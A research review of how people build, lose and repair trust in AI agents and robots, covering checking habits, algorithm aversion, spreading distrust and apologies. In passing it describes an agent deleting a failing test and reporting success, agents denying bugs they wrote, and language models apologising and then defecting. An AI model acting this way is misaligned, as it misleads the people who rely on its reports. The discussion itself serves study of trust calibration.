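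If a single success undoes the effect of a failure that quickly, people who work with a good agent will almost never be watching for faults. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the faults varied a lot in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. The drop to 9% is also suspiciously large. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent faults that came before a visible failure, so if the extra care had just worn off, they should have returned to about that rate.

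Experience did improve checking when people found out what they had missed. Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to carry out extra checks, but they directed them better and were more likely to recognise a fault when they saw one.

Without feedback on whether an AI's answers are right, people may not learn how much to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. They adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when the researchers gave them feedback based on the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The paper limits this conclusion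 to topics that people don't already understand with confidence, so it applies less to an engineer reading code in a language she knows well.

None of these experiments tests how well people catch rare errors. A third of the programmers' tasks contained a silent fault, and testing rarer faults would take much more of participants' time. If only 2% of tasks contained one, researchers would need about 3,550 tasks to observe 71 faults, or nearly 100 tasks for each of 36 participants. At almost 8 minutes per task, the average for tasks with a silent fault, each person would need about 13 hours. With faults this common, participants had good reason to stay suspicious, particularly after seeing their first results, so people at work probably catch an even smaller share of errors this subtle.

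### Surveys of regular users

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, and found no sign that those who trusted chatbots more reported checking them less. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine that can go along with trust. If so, a run of successes could raise people's trust without making them less careful.

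This may not settle the matter, because each attitude was measured with a single question and the result depends somewhat on who is in the sample. Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question gives a correlation of −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with no relationship, but also with a modest tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check them less.

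More importantly, the survey compares different people at one moment, while the loop is about how one person changes over time. Careful people may check more than others and, because their checks usually turn out well, also trust the chatbot more. In the survey's results, this could hide a tendency for each person to check less as their trust grows.

When participants in the programming experiment rated themselves more thorough than usual on a task, they had generally spent longer on it and run more tests. But participants who gave themselves high ratings overall were not significantly more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones. If survey answers about double-checking work the same way, that is another reason not to rely on them to tell who checks more.

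Following people over time avoids part of this problem. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 63.8% and then to 95.7%. The share who felt able to check whether a solution to a complex problem was correct rose from 65.0% to 72.7%, then fell to 59.1%. For problems that were difficult but not complex, it rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

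The samples are too small to show that these people lost the ability to check AI because they used it so much. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The fall from 65.0% to 59.1% appears to be a change from 13 of 20 people to 13 of 22. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their findings as exploratory.

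They also measured how confident people were in their ability to check a solution, not whether people actually checked one. Lower confidence could even be a good sign if people had been overestimating that ability.

The survey's results on test problems are more worrying. On the hardest problem, maximising profit under constraints, the share of people who thought their solution was correct rose from 63.6% in the first survey to 93.8% in the last, while the share of correct answers barely changed, from 50.0% to 47.8%. The comparison is loose, because only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem were supposed to answer the confidence question.

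People can also trust an AI too little, as Gor and colleagues' quiz teams occasionally did when they rejected good advice. An engineer who keeps checking every web form after hundreds of good ones is wasting her time, though she isn't in any danger.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also study the loop by simulating people who follow simple rules as they work with a simulated AI. The results show what those rules lead to, but not whether real people behave that way.

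The model by Ahana Biswas has 400 simulated users who face a task in each of 100 rounds. They can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer or check the answer first. They learn whether an answer is right only if they check it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker signal that errs on the optimistic side, much like the engineer who counts unread changes as successes. With a poor AI, users' trust ended at 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1 if they saw its quality through checking, and at 0.534 if they did not. The feedback loop within each user therefore made a fairly small difference on its own.

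Copying other people had a much larger effect. In some runs, users found it more attractive to accept answers unchecked when they saw others do so. As Biswas strengthened this influence, checking fell from 29% of decisions to 0.2%, and the measure of overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI had not got any worse. The model can't show that real people are optimistic about unchecked answers or copy each other this much, because it assumes both. But it suggests a hypothesis for researchers to test in real teams, that an engineer might stop reading her agent's code mainly because nobody around her reads theirs.

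A second model produced a more surprising result, but it deserves less weight. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams under several scenarios. The scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust, at 73.2, and the lowest task success rate, at 33.4%.

This looks like an extreme case of people failing to notice that their partner is bad at its job. However, the model matched a large review of human studies in only four of eight categories, and its simulated people lost too little trust after failures. According to the benchmark Kalluri used, people in human studies lose about 1.5 times as much trust through failures as they gain through successes, but in the simulations the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55. Simulated people who lose so little trust can go on trusting a robot that fails two times out of three, while real people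 would presumably notice the failures.

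## How far does a failure set trust back, and does it spread?

People who check an AI less will miss many of its failures, but they will still find out about some, often because those failures have done damage. If the engineer's agent misplaces a button on a web form, she will probably fix it and carry on. If it charges a thousand customers twice, she may stop using it, and colleagues on other projects may stop too. A learner who only counts right and wrong answers would lose the same amount of trust in both cases, because each is one failure.

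### Why some failures cost more trust than others

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw a simulated AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Some saw no mistakes. The rest saw one false alarm, either on the first image, on the last image or at a random point.

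Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on average, when a severe mistake came last. When a minor mistake came last, trust was 3.35, so lateness alone seems to have done little harm. But when Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistakes, the evidence that severity matters more at the end was fairly weak (p = 0.08). In pairwise comparisons, a late severe mistake significantly lowered trust only among the military operators. The experiment had 16 groups of about 23 people each, which is small for detecting such fine distinctions.

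The participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. By then, those who saw an early mistake had seen 13 correct classifications after it, and one of them said, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." The ideal learner from earlier, who starts at 0.7 with S = 10 and assumes that reliability never changes, would end at 0.83 no matter when the mistake came. A learner who reduces the weight of past outcomes by a tenth with each new one would end at 0.91 if the mistake came first and at 0.83 if it came last. Giving recent failures more weight makes sense when an AI might have changed, though participants had little reason to suspect that over 14 images.

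A failure's severity is harder to justify as a reason to think an AI less accurate, since a single wrong character in a program can shift a logo or delete a database. But the engineer does learn from a severe failure how much damage her agent's mistakes can do, which is a good reason to check similar work more carefully even if her estimate of its error rate hardly changes.

The difficulty of the task is better evidence of the agent's ability. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is a poor one. A good agent fails 1% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones, while a poor agent fails 10% of easy changes and 40% of hard ones. If her agent fails a hard change, the chance that it is poor rises to 18%. If it fails an easy one, the chance rises to 53%.

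This reasoning works well for people because tasks that one programmer finds hard are usually hard for others too. It is less reliable for AI, which may get a difficult algorithm right and then misread a date. One participant in Freel and colleagues' study distrusted the AI because it had erred in "a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". The researchers had chosen the images by asking other people how severe each mistake was, so the severe mistakes may also have been the ones that looked easiest to avoid.

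A failure of intent should reduce trust more than a failure of ability because it is relevant to more of the AI's work. An agent that can't fix a failing test may still be good at web forms, but one that deletes the test and reports success might do something similar on any task that nobody checks. In the first study in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either broke or respected ethical principles. Violations affected both people's trust in the AI and how ethical they thought it was, but the type of violation affected only how ethical they thought it was.

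Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, studied teams of two people and an AI over three missions. A member of the research team secretly played the AI and did something ethical or unethical. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in the AI returned to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. The researchers first measured trust after Mission 1, when the AI may already have misbehaved, so trust may have recovered only to an already reduced level. Both this experiment and the scenario study compared unethical behaviour with ethical behaviour, not with an equally harmful honest mistake, so neither can show that failures of intent reduce trust more.

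### Algorithm aversion

People may forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. The best-known evidence is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which is named for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. The paper reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants predicted how successful business students would be compared with their classmates in some studies, and how US states ranked by number of airline passengers in the others.

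In four of the studies, the researchers randomly varied what people saw first. Some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. The human was usually the participant, but was someone else in one study. Participants then chose whether the human's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In the remaining study, everyone saw both sets of forecasts.

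The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even so, they were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing a human's forecasts, which had larger errors, did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. The table shows people's confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the four studies that varied what they saw.

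| Study | Average error, model | Average error, human | Confidence in model (saw neither → saw both) | Confidence in human (saw neither → saw both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model against oneself | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| States, model against oneself (410 people) | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| States, model against oneself (1,036 people) | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |
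| Students, model against someone else | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |

The fall in confidence in the model may have been reasonable. Its forecasts were off by 23.1 percentiles on average, while predicting the 50th percentile for every student would be off by 25 if results were spread evenly from the bottom of the class to the top. Dietvorst and colleagues had told participants that the model was sophisticated and built by "thoughtful analysts", so people who then saw its forecasts had good reason to be disappointed.

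Participants had even more reason to lose confidence in their own forecasts, which were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles, worse than if they had predicted 50 every time. Yet that confidence barely fell. In the first study, relying on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. They misjudged which forecaster was better because they learned from the model's mistakes but hardly at all from their own.

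How easy a task looks also affects this comparison. In the study where everyone saw both forecasters, some people earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5. Those with the easier target were more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same as everyone else's.

Later work suggests that aversion depends partly on how much control people keep. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three more studies and concludes that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. In the 2015 experiments with students, participants had to use either the model or the human for all ten of their paid forecasts. The engineer's situation is closer to the later experiments, since she can accept most of a change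 and rewrite the line she dislikes.

People don't always turn against an AI they have seen fail. Most of the expectations Biswas and colleagues recorded did not change after an outcome, and Gor and colleagues' quiz teams kept using suggestions from agents they had muted. Algorithm aversion looks like a real tendency in a particular kind of choice, where people pick one forecaster, can't change its answers and think they could do the job themselves.

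### Does a shared history soften the blow?

Colleagues who have worked well together for years often forgive each other's mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) suggests that something similar could happen between people and robots. The paper describes "relationship equity", an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill there is between two partners. Good interactions would increase it and bad ones would reduce it. If that is right, a failure by an AI with a good history should reduce trust less than the same failure by a new one.

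An opposing view is that a good history makes failure more damaging to trust because it raises expectations. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which people expected automation, unlike human partners, to be nearly perfect and therefore reacted strongly to its errors.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an expectation can be high for different reasons. Under the simple updating rule, how far trust falls after a failure depends on both the expectation and the weight behind it.

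| Basis for the expectation | Expectation before the failure | Weight behind it | Expectation after | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious guess | 70% | 10 | 63.6% | 6.4 |
| An advertisement | 90% | 10 | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| The cautious guess plus 20 successes | 90% | 30 | 87.1% | 2.9 |
| The cautious guess plus 100 successes | 97.3% | 110 | 96.4% | 0.9 |

After a failure, someone who expected a 90% success rate because of an advertisement loses almost three times as much trust as someone who expected 90% after watching 20 successes. High expectations increase the loss when little experience supports them, while a long record reduces it. The exception is a failure that suggests the AI has changed, such as one just after an update, because the earlier record may no longer apply.

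This arithmetic makes relationship equity difficult to test. The table includes only evidence, not goodwill, yet it still predicts that trust falls less after a failure when the shared history is long. An experiment that compares new and long-standing AI teammates could therefore find what de Visser and colleagues expect even if goodwill played no part. A better test would show two groups the same record of right and wrong answers, but have the AI earn extra goodwill from one group in an unrelated way, such as taking over tedious work when the person is busy. If that group forgave the same failure more easily, evidence alone couldn't explain the difference.

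The 2020 paper proposes a model and a research agenda, not results of that kind. Experiments on failure so far offer the model little support, but they are also weak evidence against it. People who saw a late, severe mistake gave the AI the lowest trust ratings, even though they had just watched it get 13 images right. But a few minutes of watching a classifier is unlikely to create much of a relationship.

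It is also unclear how much goodwill should protect trust after a failure. Goodwill could stop an engineer from abandoning a good agent over one unlucky bug, but it could just as easily lead her to excuse the first signs that an update has made the agent worse. De Visser and colleagues allow for this by including methods for reducing excessive trust as well as for repairing damaged trust.

### Recovery through good performance

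An AI can regain trust by doing its job well again, even without apologies or explanations. The number of successes an ideal learner needs to recover her trust after one failure equals the earlier ratio between the effects of a failure and a success. She needs nine if she expected the AI to be right 90% of the time, and 49 if she expected 98%. The length of the AI's record doesn't change these numbers, because a longer record shrinks both the fall after a failure and the rise after each success. Trust in a highly trusted AI therefore recovers slowly, but such an AI should also fail rarely. This roughly fits the RescueBot result, in which one good forecast after a bad one only partly restored trust.

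Trust in automated cars can recover faster. In driving simulators, people trust a car more the longer it drives without fault. Their trust drops just after a malfunction makes the car pull over and stop, but returns to about its earlier level after more normal driving. It isn't obvious how many successes a period of driving should count as, so it's unclear whether trust recovers too fast. The stops were harmless, and a crash would presumably have damaged trust more.

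When people learn beforehand why such malfunctions happen and experience one in practice, the drop in trust mostly disappears, and the warning doesn't seem to lower their initial trust. This supports the idea that a failure damages trust most when people don't expect it. A company that wants its engineers to react sensibly to an agent's first serious bug might show them a few typical bugs before they start working with it.

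Recovery depends on the person continuing to use the AI, or at least watching it work. Someone who gives up on it after a failure sees no further successes, so nothing corrects her opinion if the failure was a fluke. Likewise, people who stop checking the AI's work no longer see its errors. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments chose once and got no more feedback before their paid forecasts, so the experiments can't show how long aversion would last in someone who kept comparing human and algorithmic forecasts.

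### How a failure changes the person's own conduct

An AI teammate may also have to rely on a person for help, and a failure can make that person less willing to give it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested this with 54 people who each played a computer game twice with a virtual robot. Each pair had to carry boxes out of a house within a time limit. Either partner could carry a light box alone, a heavy box required both, and a medium box could be carried alone, but extremely slowly.

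The robot worked properly for all participants in the first game. In the second, it worked properly for half of them, but for the other half the researchers programmed it to break eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and go for three in the wrong order. After each game, participants rated their trust in the robot and their own trustworthiness, for example by judging whether the robot could have had complete confidence in their actions.

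| Measure (game 1 → game 2) | Robot worked in both games | Robot failed in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Liking for the robot (1 to 5) | 4.10 → 4.27 | 4.42 → 2.27 |
| Rating of own trustworthiness | 48.0 → 59.3 | 45.7 → 30.6 |
| Seconds taken to answer the robot's calls for help | 12.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 30.4 |
| Number of times the person asked the robot for help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |

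Participants whose robot failed in the second game took twice as long to answer its calls as they had in the first, while the other group got quicker. They also rated themselves as less trustworthy. The effects on trust and liking were larger than those on participants' own behavior, and the apparent fall in requests for help was not statistically significant. Trust fell sharply despite a good first game, but the robot failed so often in the second that even a forgiving partner would have had trouble excusing it.

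These people may not have become less trustworthy. Anyone who has watched a robot break several boxes has good reason to finish her own box before helping it with the next one. Centeio Jorge and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour they measured could have been chosen for efficiency. Hardly anyone took the chance to break boxes deliberately, which would have been a clearer sign of ill will.

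The motive may matter less to the team than the effect. A robot that waits longer for help will deliver fewer heavy boxes, even if its own faults are no more frequent. The person may then see the falling score as further proof that the robot is useless. Similarly, if the engineer is annoyed with her agent and gives it vaguer instructions, or ignores its questions about what a feature should do, it will probably write worse code. Her low trust would then roughly match the agent's reliability under those conditions, but underestimate how reliable it is when she works with it properly.

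### How distrust travels between people

Most experiments on trust pair one person with one AI. In a larger team, people also hear about the AI from others. The National Academies committee thinks trust depends partly on reputation and the gossip that helps create it. It expects this to matter more as AI systems take on more autonomous roles.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust in an AI teammate. These opinions could spread through social and cognitive processes, particularly when the listener considered the source trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain such changes of mind, but not how common or large the changes are.

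A laboratory experiment by Duan et al. comes closer to that. It linked two teams, each with two people and one AI, in simulated reconnaissance flights with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and from one team to the other. Within a team, people formed their opinions of the AI by working with it directly, while word of mouth mattered more between teams. People also judged whoever had spread an opinion more favourably if that person was on their own team. The experiment had forty participants, and so only ten pairs of teams.

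An ideal learner would show some of this imbalance, since a failure should shift a high expectation more than a success does. Colleagues are also unlikely to tell each other about successes, such as a web form that worked.

Second-hand failures are hard to weigh for two reasons. First, people may count the same failure more than once. If the engineer with the record of 20 successes described above hears about a single failure, her expectation should fall from 90% to 87%. If three colleagues tell her about the same bug and she counts it three times, it falls to 82%. Second, her agent and her colleague's may be the same model. A fault in one copy of a model probably exists in every copy, whereas one human programmer's blunder is poor evidence about another programmer. Distrust that spreads from team to team can therefore be entirely justified if the teams use the same AI for the same kind of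 work.

### Does distrust stay with the faulty member?

A failure by the AI might also lower people's trust in their human teammates or in the team as a whole. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied 22 teams that photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Two participants acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, a week or two apart, during which the researchers staged various failures.

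Between the end of the first session and the end of the second, average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and trust in the team fell from 3.24 to 2.35. The paper is inconsistent about the scale's direction but treats lower scores as lower trust. McNeese and colleagues suggest that bad experiences in the first session carried over into the second. A simpler possible explanation is the staged cyber-attack in the last ten minutes of the final mission, which made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. Participants filled in the second questionnaire soon afterwards. This late, severe failure looked like dishonesty and could have caused much of the fall on its own.

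People in the worst-performing teams also trusted each other less. Asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate, they averaged 4.00, compared with 2.50 in the best teams. Distrust of the pilot may have spread to the humans, or a poor navigator may have both hurt the team's performance and given the photographer good reason to want to keep an eye on her. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers grouped teams by performance rather than assigning some of them a worse pilot.

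Distrust spread less in simulated army missions with robotic vehicles. After a breakdown, operators trusted their vehicle less, but they trusted their human teammates and the team as a whole about as much as before.

Team size may affect how much it matters that one member is an AI. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) compared human-AI and all-human teams that designed a fitness app by online chat. A participant following scripted communication rules played the AI. In 247 two-member teams, designers who thought their partner was an AI had less confidence in its competence and reliability (3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for a human partner) and identified less with the team. In 106 three-member teams, these differences did not appear. Perhaps a second human makes the AI less noticeable or gives people someone else to identify with.

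In the three-member teams, participants who trusted their individual teammates more later reported more trust in the team. This suggests that losing trust in one member could lower trust in the whole team, but the experiment compared teams by who was in them and did not include any planned failures.

Unethical behaviour by an AI seems to lower trust in the whole team. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied forty teams of two people and an autonomous teammate, which did something ethical or unethical in each of three missions and then apologised or denied it. Teams with an unethical teammate had significantly lower trust in that teammate and in the team. This doesn't necessarily mean that distrust spread to the other person. The AI was one of the team's three members, so someone who distrusted it should trust the team less even if her opinion of the other person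 hadn't changed.

The 2023 experiment by Schelble and colleagues measured trust in the other person separately. The AI's ethics had little effect on that trust, though they did affect how much fear, paranoia and scepticism participants felt towards that teammate. An AI's failure therefore seems more likely to damage the reputation of the AI and its other copies than that of the people who work with it.

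## Can an AI teammate win trust back?

An AI can earn back lost trust by doing its job well again, but this can take a long time. Designers can also have the AI respond to a failure sooner in words, as people usually do when they let a colleague down. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and list four usual forms: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Other experiments also include compensation as a form of repair.

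Suppose the engineer's agent has just charged a thousand customers twice.

| Repair | What the agent might say | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry that I charged those customers twice." | Expresses regret, so that the person thinks better of the AI |
| Denial | "My code was correct, so the payment provider must have repeated the charge." | Moves the blame elsewhere, so that the failure no longer counts against the AI |
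| Explanation | "I retried the payment after a timeout without checking whether it had gone through." | Gives the cause, so that the person can understand the failure and predict when it might recur |
| Promise | "From now on, I'll look for an earlier payment before I retry." | Changes what the person expects the AI to do in future |
| Compensation | "I've refunded the second charge and added a credit to each account." | Makes up for some of the harm, at a cost that may make the apology more believable |

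### A small effect on average

A 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants, and compared each type of repair with no repair at all. That comparison is needed because trust often recovers a little even if the robot stays silent. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. In Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025), Esterwood calls it statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

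A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a repair had an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person whose robot tried it would have about a 56% chance of trusting their robot more than a randomly chosen person whose robot said nothing. If the repair had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

The average effect of trust repair can be small because repairs work well in some situations and backfire in others. For example, *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that a robot could repair trust by denying a mistake, justifying it or promising to do better. But in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. In *I dont believe you* (2019), an experiment with 82 people, participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied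 a failure of integrity.

Whether the denial is true matters more for calibration. If a release failed because somebody misconfigured a server, the agent's denial corrects the engineer's mistaken judgement, but if the agent wrote the bug, a convincing denial misleads the engineer.

### Apologies and their audience

The same apology can work on some people and not others. In one experiment, 400 people worked in a virtual warehouse, checking ten boxes that a robot picked for them. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group, the robot made no mistakes. Before the task, participants rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings, and how far it could plan and act on intentions.

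Apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot had more capacity for feeling. Promises showed no clear pattern, and beliefs about the robot's ability to plan made no detectable difference to how well any of the repairs worked. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who credited the robot with feelings may have differed in other ways, such as being more forgiving in general, although that should have made promises work better too.

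This is a problem for anyone who hopes apologies will improve calibration, because the robot picked the wrong box three times in ten regardless of what people believed about its feelings. Making the robot seem more emotional might make its apologies more effective, but it would risk deceiving people without improving the robot's choice of boxes. A human appearance might not help anyway. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people rated a human-like robot's integrity lower than a machine-like robot's after both made the same apologies, denials or promises.

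Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested a drone's apology on 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched videos of a house search from the searcher's point of view, while a small drone flew ahead and reported on danger. On the second floor, the drone gave the all-clear, but the searcher then came across a thief or a smoking bomb. For half of the participants, the drone then blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

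The civilians' trust fell by an average of 1.7 points on a six-point scale after the mistake. It then rose by 0.80 points if the drone apologised and by 0.34 if it didn't. The drone had given one more piece of advice by then, but participants didn't yet know whether it was right. The 0.46-point difference therefore came from what the drone had said about its mistake rather than from better performance.

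Among the soldiers, the apology had no statistically significant effect. Some of them told the researchers that "I was wrong" is a normal thing to say in the army but "I am sorry" is not. That may explain the result, but the experiment doesn't establish that soldiers and civilians respond differently to apologies. With about 65 people in each group, an apology could easily have the same effect on both and reach significance in only one.

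Trust also fell less after a mistake when the drone had said how certain it was. One version gave a figure with its advice, such as 70% certainty for the all-clear that turned out to be wrong. Just after the mistake, civilians trusted this version 0.43 points more than one that gave no figure, although they had trusted the two about equally beforehand. Unlike an apology, an accurate figure can help someone decide whether to act on a particular piece of advice.

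### Errors are easier to repair than choices

Esther Kox, who led the house search study, later compared two explanations for the same event. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students each played two virtual military missions, following a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead.

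The partner then gave one of two explanations. In one mission it described an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it described a choice, saying it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 on the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
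|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After it described a choice, people thought somewhat better of its ability but even less of its benevolence. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no detectable difference, though both were animated characters that an experimenter controlled.

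The reaction to the choice looks sensible. Participants had learned that their partner would endanger them to save time, and they could expect it to do so again. An engineer should react the same way if her agent explains that it deleted a failing test to meet a deadline. The explanation won't repair her trust, but it helps her, because she now knows to check for missing tests when a deadline is close.

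The reaction to the error is harder to justify. A partner whose sensor is too weak to detect explosives will probably miss the next one too, yet its rating for ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0. Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, which makes little sense for a robot with a built-in sensor. Kox and colleagues also suggest that people took the admission as a sign of self-awareness and an ability to learn, but that would justify a higher rating only if the partner could learn. Part of the rise may not have come from the explanation, since every participant heard one and trust can recover without one.

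### Broken promises and repeated failures

A promise to improve raises expectations, so the AI has more trust to lose if it fails again. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues tested this in *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of a robot that kept failing in the same way and whose words contradicted its body language. Some of its apologies included a warning or a promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a review of such research, reports that trust fell further when a robot broke a promise than when it had said nothing about its earlier failure.

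A steep fall in trust after a broken promise can be rational. Suppose the engineer knows from long experience that her agent gets 20% of payment changes wrong, and it now promises to do better. She thinks there is a 70% chance that a real fix has cut its failure rate to 1%, and a 30% chance that nothing has changed. Her expected success rate therefore rises from 80% to 93.3%. If the next payment change fails, the chance that the fix was real drops to about 10%, and her expected success rate falls to 82%.

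Without the promise, her trust would have stayed at about 80% throughout, because one more failure would hardly have surprised her. Most of the 11-point fall is the loss of trust that the promise had added. For her trust to end up lower than if the agent had said nothing, she would have to draw a further conclusion, such as that she can't believe what the agent says about itself.

Repairs also lose their effect with repetition. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which none of the repairs had fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that trust may not have had enough time to recover between violations. In a World Economic Forum account of the experiment (2023), Esterwood concludes that researchers need to develop more effective repairs.

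But people who have watched a robot fail three times usually shouldn't return to their original opinion of it. Suppose a woman expects the warehouse robot to be right 90% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of ten observations. If she then sees it pick seven right boxes and three wrong ones, she should ideally lower her estimate to 80%. A repair that brought her back to 90% would make her disregard what she had just seen. It is therefore more worrying than encouraging that, in the warehouse experiment, apologies and denials stayed effective through repeated mistakes on people who credited the robot with a lot of feeling.

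### Apologies from language models

Most of these experiments used scripted robots. Chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, which apologize often and compose their own apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave biased advice, got a fact wrong or invented a citation. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, drawn from three kinds: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause of the mistake, and one that expressed sympathy for the user.

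People preferred the explanatory apology overall, but they preferred the sympathetic one after the biased advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. After the invented citation, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which means its next citation could be invented too. Someone who took this explanation seriously would trust the chatbot's citations less from then on, so an honest explanation may calibrate trust better if it fails to repair it. The experiment measured which apology people liked, not how much they would rely on the chatbot afterwards.

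A summary by the vendor OwnYourAI describes an experiment that measured how much people relied on an adviser after it made a noticeable error and apologised. They reduced their use of the advice more when it came from an AI than from a human expert. When the AI's apology gave a cause for the error, the AI regained some influence on objective tasks but not on subjective ones.

An AI's apology would deserve some weight if it predicted what the AI would do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) looked for this connection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each of four language models played against a copy of itself. The researchers told both copies the result of the previous round and let each decide whether to apologise. They then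 showed each copy the other's message and asked for its next move.

How well an apology predicted cooperation depended on the model. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to cooperate in 73% of cases if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised in this situation and then nearly always cooperated. After both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often if it apologised (49% of cases) than if it didn't (94%). In 30 games where one copy of the model had just exploited the other, and neither had any information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then defected every time.

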